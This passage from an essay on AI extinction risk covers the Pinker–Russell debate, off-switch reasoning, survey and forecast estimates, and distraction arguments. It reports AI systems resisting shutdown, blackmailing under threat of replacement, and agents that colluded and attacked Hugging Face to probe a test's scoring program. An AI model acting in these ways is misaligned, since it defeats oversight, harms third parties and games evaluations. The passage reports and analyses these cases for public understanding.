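Suppose p is 5%. A weak machine whose resistance would fail half the time does better by cooperating, even if it attaches no penalty to resistance. A more capable machine whose resistance would fail only 1% of the time does better by resisting, unless the penalty is at least 4% of the value of the task. LeCun was in effect saying that engineers will make the penalty, c, large, and Pinker's brain in a vat is a machine whose chance of failure, q, is close to 1. Both are reasonable replies to Russell. But the calculation doesn't depend on the machine's evolutionary history, so the point about alpha males counters the scenario in *The Terminator* but not Bostrom's argument. The calculation is also a reason to be cautious about good behaviour in weak systems, since a machine that cooperates because it would lose may stop cooperating when it could win.

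In the 2020 debate, Pinker addressed the subgoal of survival. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because its behaviour serves the colony. These examples show that not every complex or intelligent system preserves itself, but they don't refute Russell's claim, which is about machines that compare plans and choose the one most likely to succeed. An iPhone doesn't compare plans, and Russell's argument allows for cases like the bee's, where dying serves the goal.

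The argument is still incomplete, because it describes an ideal planner with a fixed goal and few other concerns. TurnTrout, the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the 2019 exchange had identified the right question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a trained system learns to seek it. Russell's robot shows that a harmless-looking goal can produce resistance, but not how often real training produces such a robot.

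### Would a clever machine misunderstand its instructions?

Pinker was right that literal-mindedness is a strange failing to expect in a superintelligence. Current language models usually understand what people mean, and one asked to "kill the light" would not take this as an instruction to shoot it, the misunderstanding in a joke Pinker cites from the television comedy *Get Smart*. But a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist often knows exactly what his victim wants. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something therefore counts against his claim that an intelligent machine would do what people meant.

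Rodney Brooks said a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but will disregard them if its objective leaves them out.

Pinker also objected that nobody builds a machine with only one goal, since even cars have brakes as well as engines. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system obsessed with paper clips would be "artificially stupid". Russell answered that any list of goals adds up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will always leave something out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Leaving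 a value out can be worse than giving it too little weight. If a machine has 100 units of some resource and its objective rewards only one of two uses, it will put all 100 units into that use.

Pinker asked whether AI researchers really needed to be warned against such an absurd project. He had a point about the examples, which Russell said were thought experiments. Russell also said that Bostrom did not consider the paper-clip machine a likely way for humanity to end. But the examples were meant to show that people are bad at foreseeing what an objective will lead to, and Pinker's ridicule does not refute that claim.

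Pinker answered that engineers would test the machine before giving it control of anything. Russell recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations without finding the fault in its arithmetic circuits. Testing a superintelligence would be far harder, because its effects depend on how the whole world responds. Pinker replied that the same complexity would stop anyone from building an all-conquering machine. This is a good answer to stories in which the machine foresees everything, but a machine doesn't need perfect foresight to do something its testers failed to anticipate.

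The record on accidents also supports Pinker less than he thinks. Engineers made factories and roads safer largely by studying accidents, and nobody could do that after an accident that killed everyone. Russell added that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which is what he was doing. Pinker treats the year 2000 computer bug as a false alarm, since countries that had prepared little also had few problems. Émile Torres replied in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* that one of Pinker's own sources reports a US Senate finding that the repairs had averted a crisis, though they may have cost 30% too much. Both could be partly right, because the repairs could have prevented real failures and still been more extensive than necessary.

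Russell and Pinker were closer in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and thought people would respond by making AI safe or strictly limiting its development, but only if they discussed the danger openly. Pinker worried that such discussion spreads fear and diverts effort from climate change and nuclear war.

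### Could people simply switch it off?

Pinker suggests that people could disable a dangerous machine as an astronaut does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, using a screwdriver on the computer HAL after it turns on the crew. Alan Turing had also considered turning off the power at strategic moments, without much confidence that it would work. Russell (2016) objected in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that this idea assumes superintelligent machines would be too stupid to anticipate it. He later compared switching off such a machine to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by simply putting stones on the right squares.

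The comparison with Go assumes too much, because both players in Go start with the same resources, while people would start out owning the machine's computers and electricity. Naam's point is strong because an AI that disabled its owners before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. But a machine could wait until it was less dependent, or get people to help. Pinker assumes the machine would struggle to get people to cooperate, but companies already give AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) access to the internet and other software, and customers pay for that access.

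Russell proposes removing the machine's reason to resist being switched off by making it uncertain about what people want. A person reaching for the switch then gives it useful information. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to people. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 2. If it lets a well-informed person stop the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 5, because the loss of 6 becomes 0. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. This works only if the person judges correctly and the machine is uncertain. Russell also acknowledges that the machine might find it easier to change what people want than to satisfy them.

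Pinker's final advice about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." This is sensible policy, but it requires builders to recognise such a machine in advance and everyone else to refrain from building one too.

### The quarrel over Pinker's sources

Critics also accused Pinker of misrepresenting people. For *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, Torres (2019) wrote to several of the people Pinker had quoted. Torres was then defending research on existential risk, but later helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL and attacked the movements it names. Eric Zencey said his words about the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" were quoted accurately but "taken completely out of context", since he does fear an ecological catastrophe. Kai Bird's remark that humanity is "screwed" was about nuclear weapons, not risks in general. Most seriously, Pinker had listed Russell among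 the experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe, and Russell told Torres that this was "an incorrect characterization".

Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker said he had used the quotations as apt sayings and had never claimed that the people he quoted agreed with him. Zencey had told him that apocalyptic thinking is seductive but that this "doesn't make it wrong". On Russell, Pinker pointed out that the same article gave reasons for optimism and listed ways to manage the risk.

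Pinker's defence of the Zencey quotation is fair, although a reader could easily have taken Zencey for an ally. His defence of the entry for Russell fails, because someone who thinks a danger is manageable still thinks it is a danger. A commenter on *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now* agreed that Pinker had drastically misrepresented Russell, but wanted a more temperate critique than Torres's. Pinker also wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, which attacks Torres's motive and doesn't bear on whether the quotations were fair.

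The mathematician Olle Häggström made a more relevant complaint in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019). He describes a panel in Brussels in October 2017 at which he explained Omohundro and Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals. Minutes later, he says, Pinker made an objection that the explanation had already answered. Häggström is not neutral, because he had written a paper with Torres, but Pinker's published work supports his complaint. Neither the 2018 chapter nor the 2019 essay addresses the argument that a machine might protect itself as a means to some other goal. Pinker first discussed that argument at length in the debate with Russell.

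### Goals that nobody chose

Pinker and Russell mostly discussed machines whose designers write down an objective. Today's leading systems instead acquire their behaviour in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) start from this fact in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than design it, adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. This process rewards good behaviour in training without determining why the system behaves well.

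In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet food and sex, not a wish to pass on genes. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its training in a similar way once it has options its trainers never tested. It would then pursue something strange that leaves no room for people, and remove them because they were in the way. Developers would get only one attempt, because the first system able to defeat humanity would also be the first real test of their safety methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would enforce Pinker's advice, "Don't build one".

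Much of Pinker's ridicule does not apply to this argument, because the machine it describes has no will to power, does not misread its instructions and may know exactly what people wanted. The reviewers who engaged with the argument attacked other steps. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the danger seriously, objected that a system can be imperfectly aligned with human wishes without wanting to take over. He also thought the analogy with evolution was weak, because developers can study a model in many situations and correct it, whereas evolution could do neither. Clara Collier, in a review for *Asterisk* magazine, argued that the claim that there is only one attempt depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. Adam Becker, writing in *The Atlantic*, thought Yudkowsky and Soares had offered no scientific case that superintelligence was coming.

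MacAskill and Collier make strong objections to the word "everyone" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If ability rises gradually, some systems will probably try to evade control before they can succeed, and developers can learn from those attempts. Selective breeding is also a more hopeful precedent than evolution, since people have bred most dogs to be reliably friendly to them, but breeders could rely on dogs never becoming cleverer than their owners. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason to think training might produce goals nobody intended, but they do not show that those goals would almost certainly be lethal.

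### What agents have done under test

In 2019 Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Proponents now have examples that come closer, though some are less alarming than they sound. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines one of Geoffrey Hinton's, about a chatbot that planned to copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But the chatbot had been instructed to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, and the scenario spelled out how it might copy itself. When the magazine asked about this, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it.

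He replies with the instrumental argument, which is more defensible than saying that chatbots want to survive as people do. The example adds little support, because the testers had told the chatbot that nothing else mattered. This removed any penalty for resisting, so the chatbot was behaving much as its instructions implied.

Other laboratory studies are harder to dismiss. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they faced replacement or a conflict with their employer's plans. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail. Explicit instructions against such actions made them less common but did not stop them. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

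Experiments have tested whether AI models resist shutdown, as Russell's coffee robot would. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment and found that the interference stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. They attributed the earlier behaviour to confusion over which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. LeCun's safeguards therefore work in some cases, but developers cannot yet assume that a model will follow them just because they are written down.

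In the most serious incident, from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August alongside OpenAI's own technical report, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also breached three real organisations, during evaluations that staff had misconfigured.

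These incidents refute the claim that machines do only what they are told, in the sense that reassures people, because nobody had told the OpenAI agents to attack a real company. Pinker's confidence in testing also looks too high, because the failures occurred during tests and, at Anthropic, human error helped cause them. LeCun's plan to have one machine police another looks less secure when more than half of a large group of agents can join in the same misconduct.

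But the incidents do not establish a drive for power. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and agents doing other work might behave differently. It would be evidence of such a drive if agents gathered access that was useless for the task, or tried to keep access after the task was over. METR's finding about the scoring program suggests instead that they were looking for information that could help them do well. That fits instrumental convergence, in which a machine oversteps its limits in pursuit of an ordinary goal, but it falls far short of an attempt to disable humanity. METR's judgement about motive also calls for some caution, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted.

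The attack also shows that switching a machine off can be difficult in practice, because its owner may not know what it has done. The astronaut in *2001* knew what HAL had done, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, and later paused part of its training for two weeks. This is roughly the sequence Russell had hoped for, in which an early warning leads to restrictions. That sequence depends on agents being unable to hide what they do for long, and in this case Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

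## Can the probability of extinction by AI be estimated?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Yann LeCun's estimate, second-hand, as below 0.01%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Differences in what each man was estimating can explain only part of that gap.

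Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like other technologies, think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that researchers may forecast extinction as an academic exercise. They object when a government uses the forecast to restrict people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, because it must be able to explain its reasons to the people it restricts.

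### Where a number could come from

Most estimates of risk rely on past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers (the reference class). Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, forecasters have used reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

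A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physics also gives a rough idea of how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has comparable equations for technical progress or for how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could show that a person's judgement of this risk deserves trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, about events ranging from near-impossible to near-certain, it would take about 100 million questions to show that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. They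 conclude that habitual overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

This conclusion is too strong. Most of the difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, when none of them happens, has probably been too pessimistic, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. Researchers could therefore identify people who routinely overestimate small risks. They still could not show that skill at predicting coups or dam failures carries over to forecasts about superintelligence, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

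Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons the numbers could be too low, but leave them out on the grounds that those who want restrictive laws bear the burden of proof. Even if that is a fair rule for making laws, it gives no evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

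### Asking AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll in 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as too far off to foresee, and reported that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

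In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. They pointed out that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. The same data would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his use of data.

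Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, which measured expected dates and not danger. They preferred a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or catastrophic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also combined results from several groups, which gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. This is compatible with what Etzioni's fellows said.

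AI Impacts, an American research group, has since run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 published researchers answered. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that newspapers had reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. However, the question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

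AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. They answered long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the rise.

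Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied. A commenter under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that in the previous round, researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey. If everyone who ignored the latest invitation would have answered 0%, the mean would fall from about 18% to about 1.8% and the median would be zero. That is an unrealistic extreme, but the figure for the whole field could be well below the published one. The published figure could also be biased downwards, because the leading AI companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

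AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 result by noting that four differently worded questions gave medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%, so a single loaded phrase is unlikely to have produced the number. But wording made a large difference elsewhere in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the equivalent date for automating every occupation was 2098. Since their answers about automation shifted by 56 years with the wording, they probably do not have a precise view about extinction either.

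The median estimate is also not necessarily a sign of general alarm. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance.

Other polls are even easier to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the examples of a catastrophe included a $100 billion financial loss, which is far from extinction. At a public event at Harvard, the audience gave AI-caused extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5% before the discussion. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so the result is weak evidence of what other people think.

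Agreement among people who have read the same polls is also weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that human forecasters do something similar, each starting from the last published median and adjusting it slightly.

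### Forecasters against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tried to improve on polls by holding a four-month tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they rewarded participants on long-range questions partly for predicting other forecasters' answers.

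The AI specialists' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' estimates closer together, but it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

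Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who insisted on using these figures should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had outperformed specialists in earlier research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since reported that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This removes the main reason for favouring the superforecasters' lower figure, though accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction.

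In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* divides them into the "concerned" and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

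The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an independent evaluator, such as METR, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Disagreement about the next few years therefore explained little of the dispute.

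The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the chance of extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the study's most surprising results. The sceptics thought powerful AI could do harm, but they expected it to arrive more slowly and people to have time to adapt. They also wanted stronger evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen this century. The concerned participants thought a machine more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. No single experiment can settle which starting point is right, which helps explain why weeks of argument changed so little.

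### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply the model that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works. He gave a probability for each of six claims about the period to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true:

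1. Building such systems will be possible and affordable (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
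6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year. The two claims he rated at 40% are the most contentious. Rating both at 80% would raise the product to about 21%, and rating both at 10% would lower it to about 0.3%.

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected that breaking a risk into steps makes it look too small. People hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the overall probability. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If someone splits each step in two and assigns 80% to each of the twelve, the result drops to 7%, although nobody has learned anything new. A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster, and leaves out others such as extinction caused by people who use AI to make weapons.

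These are good reasons to check the total against a direct guess, but they do not show that Carlsmith's estimate is too low. If each conditional probability is right, so is the product, however many steps there are. Listing the steps can also reveal a doubtful one that readers would miss in a vivid story. Among the researchers who reviewed the argument, Soares put the probability above 75%, while David Thorstad put it below one in a million. The six steps make it easier to see where people disagree, but they do not provide an agreed model like the one astronomers have for asteroids.

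Alex Bates raised a different problem with such chains in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, arguing that when each step is very uncertain, a few pessimistic combinations can dominate the average. He put the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

Bates's result depends on which average he uses. Suppose two equally credible models give risks of 20% and 0.2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 2%. Someone who thinks each model has an even chance of being right should expect a catastrophe about 10 times in 100, not twice. Bates's method is more defensible for combining different people's opinions, and in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk* he accepted a reasonable argument for simple averages too. He is right that the average can hide how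 much of the risk comes from the pessimistic cases, but this does not justify using the smaller number to calculate expected losses.

### Acting without a reliable number

Several people replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that a government has to act on some view of the risk, even if it refuses to write one down. Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. The notes to the Doom Debates podcast *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) go further and accuse the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. That accusation is mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

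A government that refuses to estimate the risk of extinction must still decide whether to pay to reduce it. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, and the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the risk were below that. The superforecasters' median is about 30 times this threshold, while LeCun's estimate is below it.

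The calculation's weak point is the assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a law would change the risk, which is different from how large the risk is. For climate change, economists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

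Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader's objection that uncertainty "cuts both ways" is the best reply to the essay. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that a restriction would increase it, and a sensible policy should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

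### Pascal's mugging

Some critics think proponents rely on enormous stakes to make up for tiny probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it in 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a far larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet is the better bet, even if the chance that he is honest is minute. Pascal pays, and most people conclude that something is wrong with his reasoning.

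Suppose a project has a one in ten billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 0.8 lives on average. If its supporters also count ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the same chance is worth a million lives, and the project beats one that would certainly save 100,000 people today. Nobody can tell a chance of one in ten billion from one in a trillion, so the decision depends on a number that someone has more or less invented. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint when they compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely his existence.

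However, many proponents claim that the probability is several per cent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These people chose to speak publicly, and their estimates may all be too high. But a 5% risk to 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Pascal's mugging is no objection to taking a 5% risk seriously, and a critic who thinks that figure is absurd has to dispute the estimate itself.

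The objection does apply to anyone who abandons the 5% estimate and argues that even a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction would justify action. It can also apply to a single donor or researcher, because even if the risk is 10%, one person's chance of making the difference might be one in ten billion, and that chance is as hard to estimate as the chance that the mugger is honest. But a large government's laws might plausibly change the risk by a percentage point, or an expected 80 million lives among people already alive.

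## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that talk of extinction makes it harder to deal with AI's other problems. They usually call this distraction, but the word covers four different claims. The first is that the public pays less attention to bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. The second is that money and laws go to the wrong problems. The third is that talk of doom advertises the industry's products or helps companies write their own rules. The fourth, made by Steven Pinker, is that alarm makes people fatalistic. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and none is evidence about whether the risk is real.

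### Public attention

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They complained that the letter ignored present harms: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spreads, and power becomes concentrated among a few people (DAIR, 2023). They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

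Such harms are well documented. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020 because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. In 2023 the city's police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

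In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

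Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The catastrophic headlines raised their rating of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This points towards distraction, but it just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

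Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this result, since her post announcing it called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that description. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract readers from present harms, but they did not test the effect of years of news coverage.

The experiments also can't show how concern about extinction affects budgets or legislation. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislature has limited time, so working on one bill can leave less time for another. Laws and grants also depend on a small number of officials and donors, who hear from lobbyists and may not share the public's priorities. Gilardi sensibly told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", but his experiments did not measure whether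 governments follow that advice.

### Money and laws

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. David Thorstad goes further and argues that political leaders use existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with existing AI problems.

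In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument, one of three they analyse. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. The argument requires a yes to all three questions, and they find it "largely unsupported".

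Swoboda and colleagues' best example is California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. This shows the field did not shrink, but it might have grown faster without the competition. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter DAIR had attacked.

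Later events are more mixed. Swoboda's team also pointed to an executive order by President Biden that covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That September, Newsom signed a law about catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed a bill that protects users of companion chatbots but vetoed one that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. He said the vetoed bill was too broad, not that extinction mattered more.

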